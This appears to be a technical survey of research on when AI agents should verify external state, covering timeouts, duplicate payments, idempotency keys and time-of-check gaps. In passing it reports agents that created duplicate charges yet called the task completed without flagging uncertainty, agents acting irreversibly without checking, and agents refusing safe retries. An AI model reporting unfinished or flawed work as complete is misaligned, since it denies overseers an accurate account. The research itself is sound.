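| Same information as AMV-Guard, fixed choice of checks | 1.84 | 6.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard spent 38.3% less on checks than the policy of checking everything, but 7.03% of runs still ended in harm. It seems unable to prevent most of these harms. In 6.25% of runs, the agent had misunderstood the request or proposed the wrong action from the start, and checking the facts behind an action cannot reveal that it is the wrong action. In the other runs, AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions.

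Checking everything left four times as much harm as AMV-Guard did. Some checks in the test gave wrong readings and some facts had no check at all, so a policy that checks and then proceeds can still cause harm, whereas AMV-Guard could decline to act. An approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases, but AMV-Guard let through every action that was safe as first proposed. The fixed version, which did not adapt to each reading, kept harm equally low, so adapting saved money without making the agent safer.

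A simplified version of the gate did less well on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps where checking every change cut completed runs from 35.5% to 11.0%. It completed 28.0% of runs and did harm in 10.0%. The list of facts is another weak point, as it was for the planning programs of the 1970s. When Wang and colleagues tested the gate on kinds of tools and wording that were not in its training data, it missed 4 to 8% of the critical facts and approved harmful actions in 8 to 15% of cases.

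### Saving checks for later

An agent may also have to divide its checks among events that happen at different times. It might be waiting for a payment to settle, an inspection to pass and a delivery to arrive, with only ten queries for the whole week. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BudgetPM for this problem. It has two versions, both simple statistical models trained on earlier runs. The first estimates whether a check would improve the current decision. The second is trained on schedules that a program computed with hindsight, so it can also learn to save a check for a more useful moment.

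They tested both on PM-Bench, which simulates a week of tasks that the agent should do when certain conditions are met. An agent that checked every relevant source made 195 queries a week and had an F1 score of 0.820. With a limit of 126 queries, the first version used 89 and scored 0.819, so more than half of the checks had added almost nothing to the score.

Saving checks for later helped only when they were very scarce. With limits of 10 and 21 queries, the second version beat the best fixed schedule, which concentrated checks around expected deadlines, by 1.9 to 2.6 points. That schedule needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many queries to match the second version, and checking at even intervals needed 3.5 to 4.7 times as many. But saving checks added little over always taking the most useful check at the time. The best schedule in hindsight beat that approach by only 0.7 points with 10 queries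 and 0.4 with 21, and the two did equally well with 31 or more.

A purchasing agent with one payment and one cancellation to make has little reason to ration its checks. If it is handling fifty suppliers under a strict limit on checks, it should save some for the cancellations.

### A drone that looks only when it needs to

Selective looking has produced larger savings in robotics. In *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed a navigation system for a drone whose only depth camera may be busy with another task. The system uses a learned model of space, not a language model. Between images, it updates its map from the drone's own movements, fills in obstacles it has not seen, and estimates how likely each part of the map is to be right.

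It requests a new image when two conditions hold. Doubt about the map must be forcing the drone into a clearly worse move than it would otherwise make, and the camera must be able to see the doubtful area. The first condition rules out looks that would not change the next move. (As a safeguard, the system also takes an image after five map updates without one.)

The team ran 100 simulated flights per policy in each of two scenes, one with obstacles in a regular pattern and the other with passages hidden behind obstacles. The numbers of looks are medians for successful flights.

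| When the drone looks | Regular scene: looks | Regular scene: success | Hidden passages: looks | Hidden passages: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it needs to | 7 | 98% | 16 | 97% |
| Every 2 seconds | 41 | 100% | 56 | 100% |
| Every 4 seconds | 20 | 99% | 30 | 100% |
| Every 8 seconds | 11 | 97% | 17 | 96% |
| Every 16 seconds | 6 | 98% | 18 | 53% |
| When its map is uncertain | 21 | 100% | 32 | 97% |

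In the regular scene, selective looking took a median of 7 looks, compared with 41 for looking every two seconds, but two more flights out of 100 failed with selective looking. Looking every 16 seconds did just as well there with 6 looks. The same interval failed in almost half of the flights with hidden passages, so a designer who tuned the schedule on the regular scene would have chosen badly for the harder one. Selective looking adjusted to both scenes without retuning. Looking whenever the map was uncertain took at least twice as many looks as selective looking, because much of the uncertainty was about places that did not affect the next move.

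The obstacles in these scenes don't move, so a wall the drone saw ten seconds ago is still there. A bank, however, can return a payment while the agent is doing something else. Yang and colleagues leave moving surroundings, where an agent could not rely for as long on what it last saw, to future work.

### What agents check when left alone

Most agents run without a program that chooses their checks, so the model has to decide where to look. Kazuki Nakayashiki has studied this by giving models one-line notes from earlier sessions, each linked to the record behind it, and letting them open only a few of the records. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) summarises the first study, in which agents mostly opened the records behind notes that supported the plan they already had. The follow-up described two plans to the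 models, and changing the single character that indicated which plan was active moved requests for one particular record by 78 percentage points.

An agent can reasonably check the notes that support its plan, because the plan should change if they no longer hold. But a note that rules out an alternative can also be out of date. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this case in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* by giving agents six notes and letting them open only two records. One note reported that a targeted discount had driven customers away, and it banned the discount. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, and an agent that opened the note's source would see both the ban and its withdrawal.

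Six Claude and GPT models opened that source in about one run in five. When Nakayashiki replaced both the ban and the reported loss of customers with neutral statements, they opened it in about two-thirds of runs or more. The models may treat a firm rule in a note as settled and not worth checking, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

About three-quarters of the decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, without any extra checks. Ten other models showed the same pattern, with a gain of 62 percentage points. The models could use the critical record once they had it, but they had chosen to check other records.

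The mistake here made agents too cautious, and they passed over an available option. An outdated permission could instead lead to a harmful action, but these runs did not test that. The replacement also relied on Nakayashiki knowing which record mattered, so it measures how much agents could gain from better choices, but an agent could not use it as a method.

A general instruction produced nearly the same result. When Nakayashiki told the agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options, correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150 in a set with three such notes. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not reliably help. Allowing more checks did help. Agents opened the critical record in 5% of runs with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four.

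How an instruction names its target can also affect whether an agent checks it. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 5 never opened the intended record in 40 runs when the notes gave only the record's identifier as the priority. It opened the record in all 40 runs when the notes described what kind of record to look for, but in none when the identifier was added in brackets after the description. Other models behaved differently, and the GPT-5.6 models followed both forms. A designer who wants an agent to check a particular fact therefore has to test the instruction on the model in use.

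### Records that agents leave unopened

Skipping a check can lead directly to an irreversible mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent acted without first finding out which reservation the user meant.

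When only one record matched, 36 agents built on older models acted in 80% of runs. When two matched and the search showed both, they acted in 20%. When the search showed only one match but gave the total as two, they acted in 54%. They could have found the second record with one more query, but most agents opened it in fewer than half of their runs. Agents rarely acted in runs where they opened it, and acted in about three-quarters of the runs where they didn't. The agents chose whether to open the record, so careful agents may simply be more likely to open it and less likely to act. The effect of showing the second record is stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what the search showed.

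More reasoning made one model, gpt-oss-120b, open the second record more often, from under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort to over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of runs.

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record every time and never acted. This depended on the search's count of matches, and when the search returned one match with no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. A model can't choose to open a record if nothing suggests that it exists. Zhao and colleagues sampled real lookup tools and found that, among those that limit their results, about two in five give no sign that more exist, although nearly all of these return at least ten records.

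A user's claim can prompt an agent to check. In another set of tasks, the agent had to delete a folder or deactivate an account, and the record showed one item that depended on it. Agents that acted reliably in safe cases went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about this, but in 28% when the user wrongly said the folder was empty. They also opened the dependent items about three times as often after the false claim. This resembles the SafeActBench result in which agents grew more cautious when the requester vouched for a record the agents could not find.

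When the researchers gave agents a way to restore the record, those that had held back acted more often, but agents did not become more open about the doubt. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 mentioned the second match to the user in at most half of those runs.

### Four policies compared

These experiments suggest different uses for four simple policies: checking always, at fixed intervals, when the agent is unsure, or when a mistake would be serious. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in a simulation without a language model. Each run had 20 actions, of which 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The researchers assumed that a check leaves 42% of errors in place, a dry run leaves 15% and human approval leaves 4%. A run counted as successful if no action failed.

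| Policy | Cost per action | Successful runs | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Always check | 1.00 | 58.8% | 15.5% |
| Check when unsure | 0.49 | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Check by consequence | 0.49 | 45.1% | 15.5% |
| When unsure, with dry runs and approval | 0.49 | 48.8% | 14.8% |
| By consequence, with dry runs and approval | 0.49 | 43.5% | 4.4% |

Checking by consequence prevented as many serious errors as always checking, at about half the cost, because it skipped actions that could do little damage. Checking when unsure produced more successful runs for the same money, since a failed search can ruin a run just as a failed transfer can. These rankings result partly from the assumptions. The large drop to 4.4% also depended on sending 13.8% of actions to a person, so it isn't evidence for the effect of checking alone.

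Always checking works best when checks use few resources and the agent has steps to spare. It loses its advantage when checks use more, as the AppWorld results showed. Fixed intervals suit a world that changes at a steady pace, and the drone succeeded on every flight when it looked every two seconds. But the gap between a payment and a cancellation may be a few seconds long, and a scheduled check could easily miss it. Checking when unsure helps an agent finish tasks with few checks, provided it is unsure at the right times, but it may be wrongly confident after a "success" message.

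For follow-on actions that are hard to undo, the consequence of an error is a better guide to when the agent should re-check than the chance of one. The agent still needs some estimate of that chance, or it will keep checking serious actions that almost never go wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that ranked actions by the chance of failure multiplied by the consequence, and it had the lowest average harm of all the policies they tested. Under this policy, 5.8% of runs contained a serious error and 46.3% succeeded.

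## When the agent cannot tell whether its action took effect

The rules for choosing a check account for one that sometimes misses a fault, but after a timeout, even a check that never makes mistakes may leave the agent unsure what happened. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the bank to pay A and gets no reply in time. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid A and the reply was lost. The agent must then decide whether to pay again, as well as whether to cancel the standby order with B. A gets paid twice if the agent repeats a transfer that worked, and never ships the parts if the agent doesn't repeat one that failed.

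### Five outcomes that can look alike

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) distinguishes five things that may have happened on the service's side. For the bank, these are:

| What happened | What the agent sees | Right recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The bank never executed the request | Timeout | Look, then send it again |
| The bank executed it, but the reply went missing | Timeout | Look, then leave it alone |
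| The request is still on its way and will execute later | Timeout | Send it again with the same idempotency key, or wait and ask a person |
| The bank executed part of a batch of payments | Timeout | Look, then send only the missing payments |
| The network delivered the request twice, and the bank executed both copies | Success | None afterwards; a key on the first request would have prevented it |

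An idempotency key is a label that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if it arrives several times.

The agent gets the same error whether its request never executed, did execute, or is still on its way. Retrying a payment is right only if the original request never executed. A request that is delivered twice is the hardest problem to notice because the agent gets an ordinary success message.

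### The Limbo benchmark

Li built a benchmark called Limbo to find out whether the model, the harness or the tool contract does most to prevent duplicates. It simulates six services with deliberately different contracts: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. The folder of sent emails can be two minutes out of date, and one social platform has no way to list posts.

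The agent does one of twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends by asking for every action to happen exactly once. At a chosen write, the simulator injects one of twelve faults. Some are unambiguous, such as a refusal with an instruction to try later. Others are ambiguous because the agent gets the same error whether or not the service acted. In the basic case of a late write, the request executes 90 seconds after the agent sends it, whatever the agent does. The agent can wait, list uncertain operations in its final report, or ask a simulated operator, who can see what happened and answers after 15 minutes of simulated time.

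A program grades each episode from a ledger of real effects. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is right, but the ledger still contains the duplicate charge. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, in a minimal harness and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The table gives the share of minimal-harness episodes that had a duplicate.

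| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply went missing | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Still on its way | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

(Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled results because it completed only 87% of its runs.)

The frontier models handled missing replies well because they usually checked the current state before retrying. This check failed when the request was still on its way. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found no announcement and posted again. It then listed the posts again, emailed the team and reported the task as completed. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original post also went up. Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the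 operator and ended with one post. It had the lowest duplicate rate on late requests, at 25%.

Some agents waited before looking but timed the wait badly. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate. Nearly all were using records that lag behind events, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error instead of from when the request executed. If a request executes after 90 seconds and the records are two minutes behind, it becomes visible after 210 seconds. An agent that looks after 150 seconds finds nothing, although the action has already happened.

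Frontier models duplicated more writes when they had a poor way to check whether a write had taken effect than when they had none. They duplicated 13% of writes when they had no way to check, 28% when they could read up-to-date records, and 31% when the records lagged. They asked the operator in 87% of episodes when they couldn't check, but trusted the records when they could read them.

Li also measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that an immediate look can settle, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late and doubly delivered requests, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The choice of harness made almost no difference.

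Agents re-sent irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that agents take more care when they cannot undo a mistake. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to check for a duplicate.

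The agents were more careful because they were told to make every action happen exactly once. When Li removed this instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults where checking can show whether the action took effect, and from 58% to 71% on late requests.

### Why looking alone cannot be enough

Li proves that failures on late requests are not just a shortcoming of current models. Li compares two possible worlds in which the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys. In the "lost" world, the bank never executes the request. In the "late" world, the bank executes it after a delay δ.

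1. After the timeout, the agent looks at the bank's records. They are the same in both worlds, because in the late world the payment has not happened yet.
2. In the lost world, A gets the money only if the agent sends the transfer again. A policy that always completes the task there must therefore resend by some time T.
3. Now take a late world in which δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the lag before a payment appears in the records. Up to the moment of resending, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds.
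4. The policy's actions depend only on what the agent has seen, so the agent resends in the late world too.
5. The original request then executes as well, and A has the money twice.

An agent that resends a payment request within 30 minutes will pay twice if the original takes an hour, and waiting a day leads to the same result if the original takes two days. Checking more often or using a more intelligent model doesn't help, because the proof makes no assumption about how the agent reasons. In a separate test, Li gave a checker perfect knowledge of the current state of the world, and agents using it still created duplicates in 46% of episodes with a 90-second delay.

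The proof leaves three options. The agent can accept that it may not finish the task, and ask someone or stop. If the bank guarantees that no request will execute more than Δ after it is sent, the agent can wait until Δ + λ has passed since the request and then safely look. Or the bank can accept idempotency keys, so that resending does no harm.

The proof applies to repeating the payment, not to the follow-on action of cancelling the standby order with B. If the agent finds no payment, it can safely keep that order open whether or not the payment went through, although the empty result is a poor reason to pay again.

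### Why an idempotency key works

Li's second proof is short. Suppose the agent labels the transfer with a key and sends the same key each time it tries again. Every copy of the request carries that key, including one still on its way and any extra copy that the network delivers, so the bank pays at most once. The agent keeps trying until the bank acknowledges the request, so the bank pays at least once. Together these mean that the bank pays exactly once, in all five cases. (For a batch, the bank must also resume an interrupted request where it stopped.)

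To test this, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that could create a duplicate accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For late requests it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double delivery from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 late requests that agents re-sent with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness could prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each intended action and not letting the model change it.

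A key makes it safe to repeat a payment, but the agent can't tell from the key alone whether the payment happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action took effect. One version had keys and a log of its own actions but did not query the target system after the crash. It produced no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous. The full version also queried the target and resolved all 100, though it processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The purchasing agent needs both the key and the query, because it can't decide about the standby order until it knows whether A has the money.

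### When a key does not protect

The proof assumes that the service handles keys correctly. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) describes a service that checks for a repeated key only when a request arrives, and does not reserve the key while the request is pending. The first transfer request arrives, passes the check and waits. The second arrives with the same key, passes the check because nothing has executed yet, and pays A. The first then executes without another check. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the key as soon as it accepts the first request.

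Existing payment systems for agents have had related weaknesses. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) catalogues cases in which a key was not tied to the details of its request, or in which the key check and the payment were separate operations, so two copies of a request could both pass the check. Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the period for which a key is valid as part of the tool contract, and doesn't accept an expired key as grounds for trying again. If a bank remembers keys for 24 hours, an agent that retries a failed transfer after a weekend is no longer protected against paying twice.

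Such details may partly explain why keys do not always help as much as they did in Limbo. In *UndoBench* (2026), an agent with idempotency keys still created duplicate effects in 45.4% of runs with faults, compared with 53.3% for an agent that simply retried. In the same benchmark, success without faults did not reliably predict recovery from them. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of those completed tasks when faults were added.

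### What waiting costs

If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent may be able to wait until it is safe to look. Li tested this with requests that were always 90 seconds late, and with requests whose delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, most of them short and a few very long. The harness held back any second attempt until the waiting time had passed, then let it through only if it found no sign that the first had taken effect.

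| Policy | 90-second delay: exactly once | Time per episode | Variable delay: exactly once | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
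| Keys available, agent decides | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than offering keys, because agents sometimes forgot to attach one. When the delay varied, 16% of episodes still had a duplicate after an hour's wait. A longer wait would have caught more of the late requests, but an agent could be sure of catching them all only if the service guaranteed a maximum delay, and few real services document one. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose.

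### Checking before trying again

A common safeguard is to build the look into the harness. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrote a wrapper that handles ambiguous replies before the model sees them. It sends each request with a key. If the reply is ambiguous, it pauses and tests whether the postcondition holds, with three possible results:

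- If the postcondition holds, it reports success and does not try again.
- If the postcondition does not hold, it sends the request again with the same key.
- If the evidence is inconclusive, it waits and tests again, up to a limit.

The test has to cover the whole postcondition. In one task, the agent records an invoice, and a partial failure can leave a row in the database with fields missing. A test that only checked whether the row existed would pass despite the missing fields.

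They tested the wrapper with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. This comparison favors the wrapper because the other agent was told to retry without checking and to omit keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in 20% of runs and succeeded in 80%, compared with 28% and 72% for the full wrapper. There were few runs, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

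Stronger models gain little from such a wrapper because they already check. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out every action correctly and exactly once in 77% of episodes with faults, with or without a similar wrapper that Li added. Li's more elaborate guard, which also attached keys where possible, raised the weakest of the four models tested from 59% to 76%. But on late requests, it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. Once told that the guard would check before any repeat, the model asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. Asking the operator worked, but the guard's check couldn't detect a request that was still on its way.

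Retrying without any check does the most damage. Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model receives an error. When Li switched on automatic resending, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A firm that wants its agent to check after a timeout has to make sure that the harness hasn't already resent the request.

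### Permission to retry

An agent that pays again without good evidence may be lucky. If the first request never executed, the result is a single payment, and a benchmark that looks only at results will count the decision as correct. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score whether the agent was entitled to try again, separately from what happened. They accept either of two grounds:

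- The service guarantees that a repeat with this key will have no second effect.
- The evidence shows that the original request has ended without an effect and can't have one later.

A query that returns "not found" satisfies neither condition unless the service guarantees that the query accounts for pending requests. In the benchmark, the model makes one decision after a timeout and an empty result, and the benchmark then calculates the consequences in every world that fits the evidence. For a payment, the consequences would be as follows.

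| Decision | Request has ended without effect | Request will execute later | Request executed but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Retry with a different key | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | No payment | One payment | One payment |
| Declare the payment done | No payment | One payment | One payment |

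Only a retry with the original key gives the right result in every column. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose it every time when the prompt explained the rules for keys. A second, invalid key in the prompt could mislead GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on how that key was labeled. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the outcome unresolved in 19. The study covers only four software tasks, but logs often contain keys from other operations, so a harness should not rely on the model to pick the right one.

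Agents can also be too reluctant to retry. In Retinraj's simulations, an agent had to send exactly one invoice, open exactly one ticket or make exactly one charge, and the first attempt timed out without taking effect. The service accepted idempotency keys, so a retry was safe. With a neutral error message, GPT-6.1 Sol completed none of the 72 tasks and GPT-6 Luna completed 9. When Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect and not to the number of attempts, Sol completed all 72 and Luna completed 70.

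In Limbo, by contrast, agents with a similar instruction completed 99% of tasks in which the first request had never executed. The wording, tools and harness all differed, so it is unclear why the results differ. A designer who wants one payment should still tell the agent that it may make a second attempt with the same key.

### When there is no outcome yet

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, the outcome the agent needs to know doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant who has asked a payment processor to collect money for an order. The agent has to decide whether to ship the goods, which it cannot undo, before the customer cancels. It can read four systems that may be out of date or disagree: the processor's status page, the merchant's ledger, its order system and its bank statement. It can also make a slower, authoritative query, which returns "unknown"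 until the payment has settled or failed.

In one simulated example, the agent takes over at 120 seconds, the payment settles at 300 seconds, and the order must ship by 600 seconds. At 121 seconds, no system can show whether the payment will settle, because the outcome is still undetermined. The bank statement won't show the money until 360 seconds. If the agent submits the payment again with a new key, the customer pays twice. If it waits and repeats the authoritative query, it can ship after the payment settles, halfway to the deadline.

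The benchmark has 321 tasks, including 45 pairs in which the agent has the same information in both tasks when it must first decide. The payment later settles in one task of each pair and fails in the other. Sharma tested nine policies written as ordinary programs, including a reference policy that knew the outcome in advance. Losses are relative to that reference.

| Policy | Correct | Correct under all five fault patterns | Average loss on pairs |
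|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | 32.7% | $253.53 |
| Read the processor's status page repeatedly | 54.0% | 17.4% | $116.97 |
| The same, but look again before anything irreversible | 53.5% | 17.4% | $116.97 |
| Wait for the authoritative query to return an outcome | 85.4% | 85.4% | $103.91 |

Shipping at the first sign of payment was often correct because most payments settle. On the paired cases, this policy did worst of all because it also shipped goods for payments that later failed. Looking again before an irreversible action made no measurable difference, because the agent read the same out-of-date page at the same moment. A second look helps only if it comes later or uses a better source.

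Even the best policy lost an average of $245 on tasks where the outcome arrived after the deadline. Checking cannot reliably prevent that loss, because the agent must either ship before it knows the outcome or lose the sale.

Language models handled these tasks well. On a subset of 86 episodes, Gemini 3.6 Flash was correct as often as the best program (93.0%), but its average loss was $13.99, compared with $6.30 for the program. The three models that Sharma could test used the authoritative query in 99.6% of episodes without being told to prefer it. In only 0.4% of episodes, they took an irreversible action before the outcome existed.

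This is much better than the frontier models' record on late requests in Limbo. One likely reason is that Sharma's prompt explained that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one. The form of the answer may also have helped, since "unknown" signals that the agent has to wait, while an agent may take an empty list to mean that nothing happened. Tool designers can make the same distinction by returning "pending" or "unknown" when that is the true status. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* lists an example of the opposite mistake, a success receipt that treats a processor's acceptance of a payment as final settlement.

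### What to do with each answer

After the timeout, the purchasing agent queries the bank. What it finds bears differently on its two decisions.

| What the agent finds | Pay A again? | Cancel with B? |
|---|---|---|
| One settled payment | No | Yes, if A still has the parts |
| Two settled payments | No; ask for one back | Yes, if A still has the parts |
| A pending payment | No | Not yet |
| No payment | Only with the original key, or once the bank's time limit and the lag have passed | No |
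| No way to look | Only with the original key | Not until the bank or A confirms the payment |

A settled payment with the right reference proves that the bank paid A at least once. The agent should match the reference and not just the amount, or it may mistake last month's payment for this one. It should also count the entries, because a query that asks only whether a payment exists gives the same answer for one payment and for two. Without a key, a second copy of the request could still execute later. (Someone could also reverse the payment after the agent looks, which is a separate problem.)

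An empty result proves only that the records showed no payment when the agent read them, which is enough to keep the standby order open. The SafeActBench runs with a missing record suggest that agents may not be this careful in practice.

Waiting makes sense when the agent knows how long to wait and has time to do so. If the bank guarantees that it executes or drops every transfer within ten minutes, and its records are at most two minutes behind, the agent should check the records twelve minutes after sending the request. If B will hold the parts until 5 p.m., this delay does almost no harm.

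The agent should escalate if it has no key and no guaranteed time limit, or if the limit falls after B's deadline. The person it asks must be able to find out more than the agent can. Limbo's operator could see the true state of every failed request, and the operator's 15-minute delay in answering also gave most late requests time to execute. A manager who opens the same account page as the agent will see the same empty list. Someone at the bank may be able to find the request in a queue and cancel it, and someone at A can confirm whether the money has arrived.

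Zhu and colleagues suggest that a handover include the requests already sent, their known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the actions still allowed, and the time and money already used. They also tested whether a planning program could help small models choose between looking, waiting, retrying and handing over. With the program's advice, two models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. A filter blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the advice mainly helped the models finish more of the work.

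If nobody can find out in time whether the transfer went through, the agent should report it as "sent, outcome unknown" and leave the entry out of the accounts. Zhu and colleagues accept an unresolved outcome as legitimate when the service offers no trustworthy way to tell a pending effect from a completed one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a purchase with an unknown outcome may have used up part of a shared spending limit. If the firm releases the money set aside for A, another agent may spend it before the first transfer executes, but holding the money indefinitely keeps the firm from using it for anything else. The firm therefore needs a shared record that links the unresolved transfer to the money set aside for it, and someone to update that record when the bank answers.

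## When the world changes between the check and the next action

A clear answer from the bank can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the purchasing agent checks with the bank at 5 p.m., finds the payment to A marked as paid, and asks a manager to approve cancelling the standby order. Overnight the bank returns the money because A has closed the account. The manager approves at 9 a.m. and the agent cancels the order. The agent's reading was correct when it checked, but the firm has lost its only other source of parts.

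The status of a payout on Stripe, a payment service, can change after an agent checks it. According to Stripe's *The Payout object*, some payouts that fail first show as "paid" and later change to "failed". Returned payouts typically come back within two to three business days, according to Stripe's *Manage payouts*.

The time between reading a state and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Programmers call the resulting faults time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors. The gap matters more when it is longer or when the relevant fact can change quickly. Suppose one payment in 200 is returned, with returns spread evenly over the three days after the bank marks a payment as paid. In a gap of ten seconds, the chance of a return is about one in five million, and with $10,000 at stake the expected loss is a fifth of a cent. Over the sixteen hours from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., the chance is about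 0.11% and the expected loss about $11. With the earlier threshold of about 0.03%, the agent should check again once its last reading is about four hours old.

### Slow reasoning and moving screens

Even when an agent doesn't have to wait for a manager's approval, the model takes time to read an observation and produce an action. This delay is easy to measure in computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones.

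In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separated the effect of an old reading from that of a slow response. In one task, an agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen. They kept the model call and the click timing the same and varied only which screenshot supplied the balloon's position. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, every click aimed at the original position missed and every click aimed at the latest position hit.

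They distinguish four timing failures, which would look like this in the supplier example:

- **Missed:** an alert about the returned payment disappears before the agent reads it.
- **Stale:** the bank's records show the return before the agent commits to cancelling, but the agent relies on its earlier reading.
- **Invalidated:** A has the money when the agent sends the cancellation, but the bank returns it before B's system processes the request.
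- **Late:** the cancellation reaches B after the deadline.

Observing the screen again prevents failures caused by acting on outdated information, provided the agent doesn't then think for too long before acting. Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change on the screen. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change while the model is working | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the outdated detail |
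|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Website replaces a login code once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added as much as 6.1 seconds, and by then the drifting balloon had moved. At the slowest of these speeds, the extra run caused a failure where the agent would otherwise have succeeded. An update took about a millisecond, because a small program replaced the position or the code without calling the model. Each program worked only for its own task, and none could help when a trading signal reversed and the agent needed a different action.

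An agent can also shorten the gap by deciding how to respond before it checks. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) attribute late actions mainly to the time the model takes to generate text. Their method prepares a tree of possible responses in advance, so the agent only has to pick a branch when the screen changes. The purchasing agent could similarly decide beforehand to cancel if the bank shows the payment as paid and to stop otherwise. The harness could then read the bank's record and follow the matching branch at once.

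### How often agents leave a gap

Most tasks with several steps allow this fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of the 66 contain a possible gap, in which one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it has not changed. In most runs nothing need change between the two calls, so the count measures how many tasks allow the fault, not how often it happens.

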